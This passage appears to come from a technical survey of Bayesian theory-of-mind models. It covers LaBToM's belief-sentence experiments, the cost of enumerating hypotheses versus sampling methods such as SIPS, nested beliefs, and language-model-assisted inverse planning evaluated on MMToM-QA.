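In the main experiment on LaBToM, Ying and colleagues removed this simplification by making 20 puzzles in which the player could be ignorant or mistaken. First, 42 people watched the player and wrote sentences about its beliefs, 469 of which were usable. Then 94 other people rated sentences about what the player currently believed, and 104 rated sentences about what it had believed at the start. The researchers excluded seven of the 94 and five of the 104 for guessing the player's goal poorly.

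Each puzzle had five sentences about current beliefs and five about initial beliefs. In each set, three came from people who had watched that puzzle. The researchers took the other two from different puzzles because they were implausible in this one. Including some clearly bad sentences makes a high correlation easier to reach, but it does so for every model in the comparison:

| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
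|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Without planning | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| True-belief model | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The 0.76 is lower than the 0.81 in the previous section because it reflects the language model's mistakes in translating the sentences into formulas, while the 0.81 is based on the researchers' own translations.

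Like the rival in the earlier puzzles, the model without planning uses the rule that the player moves closer to its gem. It does moderately well on current beliefs because much of the evidence for them comes from what the player sees. If the player looks into an empty box, an observer can tell, without knowing why the player went there, that it now believes the box is empty. To infer what the player believed beforehand, the observer has to explain why it walked to the box, which this model can't do.

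The true-belief model fails on both kinds of sentence because it can't represent a player who is mistaken or unsure. Its correlation for current beliefs was 0.09, close to the 0.11 for beliefs in the food-truck study.

GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, did best when its prompt contained a picture of the puzzle, a written account of the player's moves and human ratings of the four other sentences about that puzzle. Even with this help, it gave scores of 0.8 or more to many sentences that people found unlikely. These figures do not measure newer language models, which a later section covers.

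Ying and colleagues also ran a test that didn't use the ratings. For each of the 469 sentences, they compared the model's score in the puzzle that had prompted the sentence with its score in puzzles that had the same map but a different path. LaBToM gave the original puzzle the higher score for 71% of sentences about current beliefs and 70% about initial beliefs. GPT-4o did so for 59% and 38%. A tie counted as a failure, so a model that often gives equal scores can fall below 50%. Many of LaBToM's failures were on sentences that made sense in either puzzle.

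### One puzzle step by step

One of the 20 puzzles shows how the ratings change as the player moves. It has three boxes, and the player begins by walking up, away from box 3. Both people and LaBToM then rate "The player believes that box 3 is empty" above 0.5, and rate "The player believes that box 3 may contain a red key" lower. A player who thought the key might be in box 3 would have been more likely to look there.

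The player opens box 2, finds it empty and walks back down towards box 3. Both people and the model now give a lower rating to "The player believes that box 3 is empty" and, less sharply, to "The player initially believed that box 3 was empty". Both give a high rating to the statement that the player thinks a red key is more likely to be in box 3 than in box 1, because the player has passed up box 1.

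Ying and colleagues explain the smaller drop by noting that two starting beliefs fit the walk. The player may have been convinced that box 3 was empty, or may only have thought it less promising than box 2. The first explanation makes sense for a human player, who can find box 2 empty and decide she was wrong about box 3 too. It is harder to fit into BSIPS, where a player can't reconsider a possibility it has ruled out. If the player had put some probability on box 1, it should go there next. If it had been certain of box 2, it would have no possible states left, so the model's rating may depend partly on how the program handles that case.

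### Where people and the model disagree

People's ratings are less extreme than LaBToM's. Lowering β to make the observer less sure worsened the fit to these ratings. Ying and colleagues suggest that the ratings may be less extreme because people are unsure how much confidence a word like "believes" requires.

This difference barely affects the correlation, which depends on whether two sets of ratings move together. It matters more for the average distance between the model's rating and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the researchers' own translations, the figures were:

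| Average distance from human ratings | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.195 | 0.193 | 0.196 |
| Without planning | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.219 |
| True-belief model | 0.475 | 0.482 | 0.466 |

By this measure, LaBToM is hardly better than the model without planning, and slightly worse for current beliefs. But it is much better at predicting which sentences people will rate higher. Predicting the ratings themselves would require making its scores less extreme.

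People also seem to adjust the meaning of words to the situation. In one puzzle, the player passed up box 1 and went to look in box 3, apparently confident that it held a key. People still gave a high rating to "The player is unsure which box has a key", but LaBToM, which uses the same threshold for "unsure" in every puzzle, gave it a low one. Claims about knowledge are another exception, since people want the player to have a good reason for its belief.

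People and LaBToM also disagreed about the sentence "The player initially believed a red key was most likely in box 2", which takes several steps of reasoning to judge. By the second time people gave ratings, it was clear from the player's path that it didn't need a blue key, so it was looking for a red one, and it had chosen to look in box 1 before box 2. LaBToM gave the sentence a score of zero, but people's ratings of it went up. Ying and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't work through such a series of implications on their own. The last step doesn't always hold, though, because a player may open a less likely box first if it is closer, as in the corridor example.

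### How much the fitting matters

The researchers chose LaBToM's β and its thresholds for words such as "believes" and "likely" to maximise the correlation they reported, which could make the model look better than it is. To find out how much, they searched for the thresholds that gave the *lowest* correlation, staying within 0.2 of starting values taken from earlier studies of what people mean by these words. The lowest correlation was 0.71, still well above GPT-4o's 0.52. It should probably be compared with 0.81 rather than 0.76, because the other figures in this analysis match those for the researchers' own translations.

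The fitting also changed little. It raised the threshold for "uncertain" from 0.50 to 0.70 and the one for "likely" from 0.60 to 0.70, and left the other eight at their starting values.

The choice of β matters more for initial beliefs than for current ones. As β varied from 0.5 to 4, the correlation for current beliefs stayed between 0.75 and 0.81, while for initial beliefs it ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. This makes sense because the observer has to infer initial beliefs from the player's choices, and β determines how much each choice reveals. LaBToM did better than its two simplified versions at every value of β, so fitting β can't explain its advantage.

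### Deciding when to watch someone

People also use inferences about others to decide whom to learn from. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, tested this with a game where participants must reach a treasure chest. A coloured barrier may block the way, and only one of several wizards has the amulet that opens it. On each turn, participants can spend 3 points to move one step or 1 point to watch another character take a step. Approaching a wizard takes 5 points, and unspent points count towards a bonus.

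The model compares the cost of searching alone with the expected cost of watching first:

$$Q_{\text{watch}} = \sum_i p_i\,(c\,T_i + C_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of hypothesis *i* about the other character's goal and belief, and *c* is the cost of watching one step. $T_i$ is the number of steps until the character reveals who has the amulet or proves the hypothesis wrong, and $C_i$ is what the participant would have to spend afterwards.

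For example, suppose that a participant would lose 40 points by searching alone. The other character is equally likely to be fetching the amulet or heading for a chest with no barrier. If it is fetching the amulet, the participant learns which wizard is the right one after watching for four steps, then loses 21 points on the journey. If it isn't, the participant learns this after two steps and still loses 40 points searching alone. The expected loss from watching is 0.5 × (4 + 21) + 0.5 × (2 + 40) = 33.5 points, which is less than 40, so watching is worthwhile.

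The researchers recruited 321 people for four experiments and analysed data from 298. They correlated the number of steps people watched with the model's predictions:

| People analysed | Characters to watch | Chests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | One expert | 1 | 0.94 |
| 94 | One expert | 3 | 0.91 |
| 78 | Two experts | 3 | 0.90 and 0.93 |
| 73 | One expert, one novice | 3 | 0.90 (expert), 0.95 (novice) |

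People chose whether to watch an expert, who knew which wizard had the amulet, or a novice, who didn't. Like the model, they chose the novice when there were few wizards and the novice stood near one of them, because the novice's next moves would quickly reveal where the amulet was. When there were many wizards, both people and the model chose the expert, because the novice could rule out only a few wizards.

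These correlations are stronger evidence than LaBToM's in one respect, because the researchers set every parameter in advance and used the same values in all four experiments. The model also has little room for improvement, since random halves of the participants correlated with each other at 0.83 to 0.92, after a standard correction for the smaller groups. A version of the model that inferred goals and beliefs but ignored the cost of watching tended to watch too long. A version that weighed costs without inferring goals or beliefs also did much worse than the full model. People still watched more than the full model predicted, perhaps out of curiosity or caution.

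All four models in the study, including the simplest, predicted the total number of points people spent. Good agreement on this easy measure therefore didn't show which model was right, as with the rule of thumb in the maze study.

The program gives one particle to each combination of goal and belief, so it evaluates every combination, as BSIPS does. But the study tests false beliefs very little. Experts always know the truth, and participants know who is an expert. The only characters who lack knowledge are the novices in the last experiment, and they have no false beliefs. They try the nearest wizard until they find the amulet. The study also measured how long people watched, and two people could watch for the same number of steps but draw different conclusions about what the character believed.

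### Agreement with people and accuracy about the agent

Together, the experiments give good evidence that people's judgments depend on something like joint inference about goals and beliefs, at least in small worlds with clear rules. Participants in the puzzles learned the rules in a tutorial and answered comprehension questions. The models had the same information, so neither people nor models had to work out which explanations to consider.

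The correlations also use ratings averaged across participants. If half the participants were sure that a sentence was true and half were sure it was false, the average would be 0.5, and a model that gave 0.5 would match that average exactly without describing any participant. A good fit to the average therefore doesn't show that each person reasons as the model does.

A model can also match people's judgments and still be wrong about the agent, if people tend to misread that kind of behaviour. When LaBToM disagrees with people, it may sometimes be right. The ratings can't show whether the model or people are right, because the players and students were animated characters. The researchers designed their movements to suggest particular mental states, and there was no separate record of what the characters believed. In the puzzle experiments, participants earned a bonus for identifying the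 player's goal, but no comparable bonus for rating its beliefs.

A direct test would need an agent whose beliefs the researchers could establish independently. They could ask people playing the puzzles, before they move, what they expect to find in each box. They could also plant a false belief by telling a player that the key is in box 2 when it is in box 3, then check whether the observer infers the mistake from the player's path. A computer-controlled player would be easier to study because its beliefs would be on record. But if it chose its actions with the same Q_MDP approximation and Boltzmann policy as the observer's model, the test would show only that the inference works when the model of the agent is correct.

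## What enumeration costs and how sampling reduces it

BSIPS gets an exact answer by updating every hypothesis after every action. On a 1.9 GHz laptop, this took Ying and colleagues about 0.1 seconds per action for 120 hypotheses and up to 20 seconds for their longest list of 5,940. At 20 seconds per action, an observer could not keep up with someone who takes a step every second.

### How the cost grows

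The table extends these figures to larger problems with four goals. The first two times are measurements. The others are estimates, calculated using the same time per hypothesis as on the longest list.

| Possible states | Particles in a belief | Beliefs | Hypotheses | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 120 | 0.1 seconds |
| 9 | 3 | 165 | 5,940 | 20 seconds |
| 20 | 3 | 1,540 | 123,200 | 7 minutes |
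| 50 | 3 | 22,100 | 4,420,000 | 4 hours |
| 9 | 6 | 3,003 | 108,108 | 6 minutes |
| 9 | 10 | 43,758 | 1,575,288 | 1.5 hours |
| 20 | 6 | 177,100 | 14,168,000 | 13 hours |

Fifty states is not many. In the puzzles with nine states, there are three boxes, and either one holds a red key or two hold a red key and a blue key separately. With *m* boxes, the same rule allows *m*² states, so seven boxes already give 49. If every box could either hold a key or be empty, regardless of the others, each extra box would double the number of states. Ten boxes would give 1,024 states and about 735 billion hypotheses, and BSIPS would take 78 years per action.

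A finer belief grid takes much more computation even when the number of states stays the same. With 9 states, going from 3 particles to 6 adds almost as much computation as going from 9 states to 20. Ten particles would be enough to represent Harold's 90% confidence that the library was open, but inference would take an hour and a half per action.

These estimates are probably too low. The longest list is 50 times as long as the shortest but took 200 times as long to update. If the time kept growing at that rate, 20 states would take about 20 minutes per action and 50 states about 44 hours, though two measurements are too few to establish a rate. A finer grid also makes each hypothesis slower to update, because the player's confidence can be spread over more states and the observer has to average over all of them.

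### What stored path costs save

BSIPS already stores its shortest-path costs and reuses them across beliefs. With four goals and 50 states, there are only 200 combinations of goal and state to search, compared with 4.42 million hypotheses. The number of searches grows linearly with the number of states, while the number of hypotheses grows roughly as the fourth power.

Storing the costs doesn't make any single search shorter, and searches take longer on bigger maps. The player's position is also part of the state, so most steps require new searches. For every hypothesis on the list, the observer still has to update the belief, average the stored costs and adjust the weight.

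Some of that repetition is unnecessary, because two hypotheses that differ only in the contents of the boxes give the same predictions until an opened box eliminates one of them. The published pseudocode computes those predictions separately for each hypothesis. Computing them once for each pair of goal and belief would reduce the number of calculations from 4.42 million to 88,400, and the running time from four hours to about five minutes, without changing the result. This shortcut would fail if the player could see something hidden from the observer, because the player's belief would then depend on facts the observer doesn't know.

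### Beliefs without a grid

The grid is an approximation, since a real agent can have any degree of confidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives the exact calculation, called the *inverse filter*. In one example, a radar tracks a drone and acts on its estimate of where the drone is. The drone's operators know the true position, see the radar's actions, and want to infer the radar's estimate.

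Let $\eta_t(b)$ be the observer's probability density for the agent's belief *b* at step *t*. If the agent makes an observation, updates its belief and then acts, the next density is

$$\eta_{t+1}(b') \;\propto\; P(a_{t+1} \mid b') \int P(b' \mid b, s_{t+1})\, \eta_t(b)\, db$$

The factor $P(b' \mid b, s_{t+1})$ is the probability, given the true state, that an agent with belief *b* would see something that changes its belief to *b′*. The observer adds this up over every belief the agent might have held before, then multiplies by the probability of the action for an agent with belief *b′*. This version assumes the observer knows the state and how the agent chooses actions. An observer who didn't know the goal or the state would need a separate density for each combination of goal and state.

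The integral is hard to compute because it covers infinitely many beliefs. BSIPS replaces it with a sum over the grid. Knowing the agent's exact starting belief would also make the sum finite, but it could still be large. If the agent can make $Y$ different observations at each step, it could hold any of up to $Y^t$ beliefs after $t$ steps. With two possible observations, that limit is over a million after 20 steps. The box puzzles avoid this growth because the state determines what the player sees.

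Krishnamurthy also describes a case that is easy to compute. If the drone's motion is linear and all the noise is Gaussian, the radar's belief is a bell curve, fully described by its mean and spread. The radar updates both with a Kalman filter, the standard tracking method for this case. If the radar's actions are a linear function of the mean, the observer can infer the mean with a second Kalman filter, which takes the same amount of computation at every step. But a bell curve can't represent a belief about which of several boxes holds a key.

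### Keeping a sample of hypotheses

*Sequential Monte Carlo* replaces the full list with a sample. The observer draws, say, 1,000 hypotheses from the prior, then simulates and reweights them as BSIPS does. After a few actions, a handful of hypotheses usually have most of the weight. The observer then *resamples* by drawing a new set of 1,000 from the old one in proportion to the weights, so hypotheses with high weights get several copies and those with low weights tend to disappear. The amount of computation depends on the size of the sample, however long the full list would be. Researchers also call the sampled hypotheses particles, but these are different from the particles that make up a player's belief.

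An observer who resamples hypotheses may discard the right one before the evidence for it arrives. In the corridor example, the hypothesis that the player wants the locked gem and is 90% sure of the wrong box has a probability of only 0.10 after the player's first two steps left, but 0.70 by the end of the walk. An observer who resampled 10 hypotheses after the second step would lose it about a third of the time.

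About one time in five, the sample would have no hypothesis in which the player wants the locked gem and the key is in box R. When box L turned out to be empty, the observer would become certain that the player wanted the free gem, and nothing the player did afterwards could correct this. A sample of 50 would almost never have this problem, but it would be larger than the full list, which has only 12 hypotheses. A sample is especially likely to lose the correct hypothesis when the player has a false belief, because the player's actions may fit another goal better until they discover their mistake.

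Observers can resample less often by first checking the *effective sample size*:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where the weights $w_i$ sum to 1. If all the weights are equal, this is the number of hypotheses, and if one hypothesis has all the weight, it is 1. At the end of the corridor walk, six hypotheses remain, but their effective sample size is only about 1.9.

In *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025) use this check to infer where a moving agent is going. Each hypothesis specifies the goal area's location and size and the arrival time. They sample only these quantities and use a Kalman filter to track the agent's position under each hypothesis, so they need fewer samples than if they sampled positions too. When the effective sample size falls below a threshold, they copy the hypotheses with the highest weights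 and put the rest at random places on the map. This allows a goal that has dropped out of the sample to return, but the observer also spends time on many poor guesses. The method still needs a large sample because each hypothesis keeps the same goal until the observer discards it.

Wang and colleagues also warn against reducing the sample to one answer. If three goals in different places have nearly equal weights, the one with the highest weight is wrong about two-thirds of the time, and the average of their locations may lie outside all three goal areas.

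### Planning only as far as the agent has gone

A smaller sample doesn't make planning itself any cheaper. One approach is to work out the best action from every state for each possible goal before the agent moves, but the observer then plans for many states that the agent never reaches. The original SIPS of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues plans as it goes. Each sampled hypothesis has a goal and a partial plan, and the algorithm does the following when a new observation arrives:

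1. If the plan already covers the present step and state, reuse it. Otherwise, run a limited search from the present state and add the result to the plan.
2. Multiply the hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation, given the state that the plan predicts.
3. If the effective sample size is too small, resample, and then try changing the hypotheses in the new sample.

The last part, *rejuvenation*, makes two kinds of change. One proposes a goal that seems close to the agent's present state, which can bring back a goal the sample had lost. The other finds roughly where the plan and the observations began to differ and replans from there. SIPS then accepts or rejects the change with a probability that depends on how well the old and new versions fit the observations.

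Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with an observer who plans in advance. The accuracy figures below are how often each method ranked the right goal first after three-quarters of the agent's actions. The times are averages per step and include the planning done before the first step.

| Task | Goals | States | SIPS: time | SIPS: accuracy | Planning in advance: time | Planning in advance: accuracy |
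|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 2.6 s | 0.67 | 0.2 s | 0.92 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 0.9 s | 0.74 | 154 s | 0.33 |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 4.2 s | 0.91 | 64 s | 0.56 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 28 s | 0.87 | 1,069 s | 0.05 |

In the Taxi task, a taxi takes a passenger across a small grid. The task has only 125 states, so planning in advance is faster and more accurate. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker targets up to ten computer servers, which creates far too many states to cover in advance. SIPS used 10 samples per goal in these tests, without rejuvenation.

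The accuracies of 0.33 with three goals and 0.05 with twenty are no better than guessing. The researchers limited planning to 250,000 iterations, which was not enough for these tasks. They also tested a version that was given the states the agent would visit and concentrated its planning there. An observer watching live can't know these states ahead of time. This version's accuracy in the three larger tasks was 0.80, 0.96 and 1.00, higher than that of SIPS. So SIPS did better than ordinary advance planning mainly because it concentrated its planning on the relevant states.

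SIPS infers goals and plans but does not track beliefs. Ying and colleagues say that larger belief problems will also need sampling, and suggest sampling the starting states in BSIPS. Their experiments use only the exact version, so they don't show how often a sampled version would fail to track a player's false belief.

### Proposing goals from the actions

SIPS still starts from a fixed list of goals. Exact goal inference takes time proportional to *G* × *B* × *T*, where *G* is the number of possible goals, *B* is the maximum number of search steps the observer spends on each action and goal, and *T* is the number of actions the agent takes. Doubling the number of goals only doubles the time, but *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* cites a 2013 suggestion by Blokpoel and colleagues that *G* may itself grow exponentially with another feature of the problem. For example, if a player could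 want any combination of ten gems, there would be 1,023 goals. The paper also cites 2013 work by Kwisthout and van Rooij for the claim that enumeration makes inference intractable when the space of possibilities is large. Neither concern applies to a short list of goals with a fixed limit on planning.

In the paper's version of Block Words, an agent can spell between 145 and 807 English words from 9 to 11 lettered blocks. After each action, the model uses the statistics of English spelling to propose a few completions of the partial words on the table, rather than checking every word. It then checks whether an agent with each proposed goal would have taken the actions so far. For example, "pink" is a natural way to complete "ink", but it becomes unlikely if the agent has put "t" on top of the "p" needed to spell it.

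The model proposes some words more often than others, so it divides each new hypothesis's weight by the probability of proposing it. Otherwise, a word would seem more probable just because the model proposes it often.

With 807 words and 10 actions, exact inference needs 8,070 rounds of planning. If the model instead proposes two new words after each action and keeps at most two, it needs about 130 rounds, even though it has to test each new word against all the earlier actions.

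The researchers asked 100 people to type their guesses as they watched the blocks move, then measured how much the models' guesses overlapped with people's on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). The full model scored 0.33 to 0.36 depending on the number of samples, and it scored highest with only two. Exact inference scored 0.31, and proposals without inverse planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. These differences are small, and the better evidence that people combine proposals with inverse planning comes from scenarios where some natural completions made no sense given the agent's actions. In those scenarios, both people and the full model were considerably more accurate than the proposals alone.

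With sampling, misleading early actions lead to bad proposals. In one scenario, the first moves suggested "atom" and "custom", and both people and the model kept these guesses even after the evidence counted against them. Exact inference is less vulnerable to this because it evaluates every word from the start.

Proposals could also reduce the number of beliefs to consider, though this model infers only goals. Ying and colleagues suggest that people may consider only the beliefs that matter for someone's goal. In the corridor, for example, a single hypothesis could cover everything a player who wants the free gem might believe, without changing the inferred goal.

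### Starting with a simpler model

An observer can also begin with a model that leaves out some mental states and add them only if needed. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, take the idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people usually settle for a good enough option instead of comparing all of them.

Pöppel and Kopp tested their approach on the movements of people who had to find an exit in one of six mazes. Some participants saw the whole maze and a single exit. Others saw four exits but couldn't tell which was theirs until it came into view, and a third group was unsure of the path. Pöppel and Kopp built a simple, specialised model for each kind of uncertainty and a full model that covered all the mental states together. Their switching observer uses one simple model until it no longer explains the person's behaviour well enough, then tries another.

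Switching predicted people's next moves better than the full model did, and it took less computation. One possible reason is that the full model gives some probability to kinds of uncertainty that the person doesn't have, which makes its predictions less definite. The result is useful because it comes from people's actual moves, while most studies of these models use paths designed by researchers. However, good predictions are only indirect evidence that the observer has inferred the right belief.

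It can be difficult for the switching observer to notice when its simple model has failed. Suppose an observer in the corridor starts with the true-belief model. With β at 1, this model gives a probability of 0.19 to box L being empty when the player opens it, and then 0.13 to the player turning right. Neither event is rare enough to show that the model is wrong. An observer who switched after every event this unlikely would often switch needlessly, while one who waited for stronger evidence would go on believing that the player wanted the free gem. After switching, the observer also has to reinterpret the earlier actions using the longer list, so the approach saves time only if the simple model is usually good enough.

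### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

So far, the agent has had beliefs only about its surroundings. Two people who are trying to meet or outwit each other also have beliefs about each other's beliefs. The *interactive POMDP* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends the POMDP to these situations by including other agents' beliefs in what an agent is uncertain about.

The number of possible beliefs then grows extremely fast. Suppose two players each have a belief about which of two boxes holds a key, and three particles represent each belief. The first row below gives the number of possible beliefs about the key alone. Each later row gives the number of possible beliefs about both the key and the other player's belief from the row above.

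| Belief | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|
| Where the key is | 4 |
| Where the key is and what the other player believes about it | 120 |
| One level deeper | 2.3 million |
| Two levels deeper | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |

In the second row, for example, there are 2 × 4 = 8 combinations of box and belief, and 120 ways to distribute three particles over them. With nine states instead of two, the 120 would become 547 million. These counts leave out any uncertainty about the other player's goal.

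*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming language called memo to write models of this kind. In one example, Ali chooses a bar based on its quality and distance from his work, and Zoe chooses where to go in the hope of meeting him. A "thinks" statement contains Zoe's model of Ali, and programmers can nest such statements to any depth. Memo runs many calculations at once on graphics processors, which makes each level faster to compute, but the number of possibilities still grows.

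Memo also prevents a mistake that is easy to make in nested models. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali, who has gone to one of two equally attractive bars. She doesn't know which one he chose, so she has a 50% chance of meeting him. Chandra and colleagues show that a natural-looking program in WebPPL, a general language for probabilistic models, instead makes the meeting almost certain. The program treats both people's choices as unknown and gives more weight to combinations in which they meet, as though Zoe could control where Ali went. Memo rejects programs in which an agent's choice depends on something the agent doesn't know.

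The usual way to limit the computation is to stop after a level or two. Pöppel and Kopp cite a 2015 study by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, which found that people usually reason only one or two levels deep, although they can manage six or seven. Similarly, characters in PsychSim, a program researchers used to simulate school bullying, have beliefs about what others believe, but not about what others think *they* believe. An observer with this limit couldn't recognise a bluff that depends on the deeper level, such as a player walking to the wrong box because it expects a rival to work out where it thinks the key is.

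## Using language models to propose hypotheses and judge actions

To build the observers described so far, a researcher has to write down the environment's facts and rules by hand, list the possible goals and beliefs, and supply a planner that computes each action's cost. This is manageable for a puzzle with three boxes, but much harder for a furnished kitchen or a story in ordinary English. Since 2023, researchers have used language models for parts of this work while keeping the Bayesian calculation.

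### Translating a description into a puzzle

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, use a language model only as a translator. Their scenarios describe a game show in which Alice crosses an obstacle course to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy. Each scenario gives the layout, the rules and a few of Alice's actions. NIPE then works in three steps:

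1. GPT-3.5 sees two or three examples of sentences paired with code and translates the new scenario. "The bronze trophy is behind a red door" becomes a condition on the map, and "any key opens any door" becomes a rule in a standard planning language.
2. The program discards code that won't run and draws a map that meets the conditions.
3. Ordinary inverse planning, with shortest-path costs and a Boltzmann policy, gives the posterior over trophies.

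The prior favours trophies that take less effort to reach. In one scenario, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver is three steps south, and the bronze is five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. Her first three steps fit silver and bronze equally well, so the prior makes silver more likely, by 5 to 3. Her fourth step takes her past the silver trophy, which makes sense only if she wants the bronze. NIPE and the human participants favoured bronze, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when asked directly, favoured silver.

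Across 18 scenarios and 46 participants, NIPE's correlation with human judgments was 0.93. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.66 on its own, and a chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.10. When a key could open only doors of a *different* colour, GPT-4's correlation was near zero and GPT-3.5's was negative, as if it had assumed the opposite rule. GPT-3.5 could therefore translate the rules well enough for a planner, even though it couldn't reason from them itself. The comparison slightly favours NIPE, since its translator saw examples and the models tested alone didn't.

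NIPE infers only goals. A faulty translation can also still run. If the language model had written "same colour" instead of "different colour", the planner would have solved the wrong puzzle without any sign of an error.

### Asking a language model how probable an action is

NIPE still needs a planner, and planning is slow in a house with many cupboards. In *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced the planner with a language model. They also made 600 questions about the goals and beliefs of simulated people looking for objects in apartments. The people appear in 134 videos, each with a written description. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50% on average.

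The BIP-ALM system uses a language model to estimate how probable an action is, since a language model can assign a probability to any continuation of a text. The prompt states the scene, a goal, and the places where the person thinks the object might be. The system uses the probability of the words for the observed action as the probability of the action. GPT-4 converts the written description into facts such as "the apple is in the fridge", and a vision system does the same for the video. A much smaller model, GPT-J or LLaMA 2, computes the action probabilities. The researchers fine-tuned both smaller models on 1,000 other simulated videos with records of the person's goals and beliefs.

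In one question, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains two cupcakes and a plate. If she has been trying to get a water glass, does she think there is one in the microwave, or that there isn't? BIP-ALM compares the two hypotheses with a ratio:

$$\frac{P(g_1, b_1 \mid \text{evidence})}{P(g_2, b_2 \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(a_t \mid b_1, g_1)}{P(a_t \mid b_2, g_2)} \times \frac{P(b_1 \mid \hat b_{t-1}, s_t)}{P(b_2 \mid \hat b_{t-1}, s_t)} \times \prod_{\tau<t} \frac{P(a_\tau \mid \hat b_\tau, g_1)}{P(a_\tau \mid \hat b_\tau, g_2)}$$

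Here $\hat b$ is the system's estimate of what Elizabeth believed earlier. The final product covers her earlier actions and equals 1, because her goal and earlier beliefs are the same under both hypotheses. The middle factor compares how probable the two beliefs are given what she has seen. She hasn't looked in the microwave yet, so suppose this factor is also 1. The fine-tuned LLaMA 2 assigns 1.82 times as much probability to her opening the microwave if she thinks it contains a glass than if she doesn't. The probability that she thinks so is therefore 1.82 / (1 + 1.82) = 0.65. There is no glass inside, so BIP-ALM has inferred a false belief, while GPT-4 chose the other answer.

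The earlier actions matter when the hypotheses have different goals. In one question, Karen opens an oven containing a cupcake and a plate, then closes it, and the two hypotheses are that she wants a plate and that she wants a salmon. Opening the oven favours the plate, which is inside, but closing it without taking anything favours the salmon. Together, the two actions give a likelihood ratio of 1.32 in favour of the salmon, or a probability of 0.57 with even prior odds.

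BIP-ALM assumes that the person starts out thinking the object could be anywhere and rules out places after looking, so only the belief at the latest step can be false. BSIPS, by contrast, also has to infer what the player believed at the start.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when people and models had only the written description. The two rows above the human scores are for Bayesian systems.

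| | True belief | False belief | Goal after the person looks inside and takes nothing | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 97.0 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 48.0 |
| o3-mini (early 2025) | 83.1 | 47.6 | 38.7 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (early 2025) | 92.0 | 50.2 | 45.0 | 61.5 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 (2024) | 89.0 | 68.0 | 50.7 | 70.5 |
| Scalable planner with Llama 3.1 405B (2025) | 90.1 | 70.5 | 75.3 | 77.8 |
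| People | 96.0 | 95.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |

GPT-4's 12% on false beliefs is far below chance, which suggests a consistent mistake: it mostly reported what was in the container as what the person believed, as three-year-olds do with Sally's marble. Adding the video raised BIP-ALM's overall score to 76.7% and people's to 93%, while GPT-4V, the 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 44%.

The small language model GPT-J scored 50.7% on the text questions by itself, no better than guessing. Inside BIP-ALM, it scored 61.0% without fine-tuning and 71.7% with it. Some of the gain from 50.7% to 61.0% may come from GPT-4, which prepares the facts for BIP-ALM, rather than from the Bayesian calculation.

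The belief questions are also easier than they look. They are designed so that people always expect to find the object in the container they are about to open, and never expect it in one they passed without checking. Anyone who knew these two rules could answer all 300 questions without estimating a probability. A high score shows that a system can separate beliefs from facts, but not that it weighs evidence well.

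### Steering a large model with a small one

Fine-tuning a very large model is expensive, but small models know less about the world. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* gets round this by fine-tuning a small model and transferring the change to a large one. The large model's probability for an action is multiplied by a correction:

$$P(a) \;\propto\; P_{\text{large}}(a) \times \frac{P_{\text{small, tuned}}(a)}{P_{\text{small, untuned}}(a)}$$

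Suppose Karen wants a plate and has just found one in the oven. The large model gives equal probability to taking the plate and closing the oven. Tuning doubles the small model's probability of taking the plate, from 0.4 to 0.8, and cuts its probability of closing the oven to a third, from 0.6 to 0.2. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these factors gives 1 and 1/6, so its corrected probability of taking the plate is 1 / (1 + 1/6), or about 0.86. These numbers are invented, but the system does this calculation for every action.

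The paper argues for large models because small ones handle long tasks poorly. In a household simulator, planning accuracy fell as the number of steps grew for Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but held up for the one with 405 billion. On MMToM-QA, whose videos average 36 actions, tuning made more difference than size. With both video and text, the untuned 405-billion model scored 69.4% when used in the Bayesian calculation, a tuned 8-billion model scored 75.7%, and the two together scored 81.3%. Combining them requires three models instead of one to compute each action probability.

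### Comparing predicted actions with observed ones

A system can also have the language model predict what someone would do, instead of estimating how probable a given action is. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a robot that builds with a person. The two have nine coloured pieces and must make one structure that looks right from both sides, but each has a picture of only their own side. The robot must infer the person's picture from the pieces they place and what they say.

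For each set of beliefs the person might hold, a language model lists plausible actions and then scores how well the person's actions so far match the list. The robot uses this score as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A separate program checks that the robot's own actions are physically possible.

This likelihood scores the person's whole history, so the robot would count early moves repeatedly if it multiplied a new score into its running estimate after every turn. A first move that favoured one hypothesis by 2 to 1 would favour it by 8 to 1 after three turns, even if the later moves favoured neither hypothesis.

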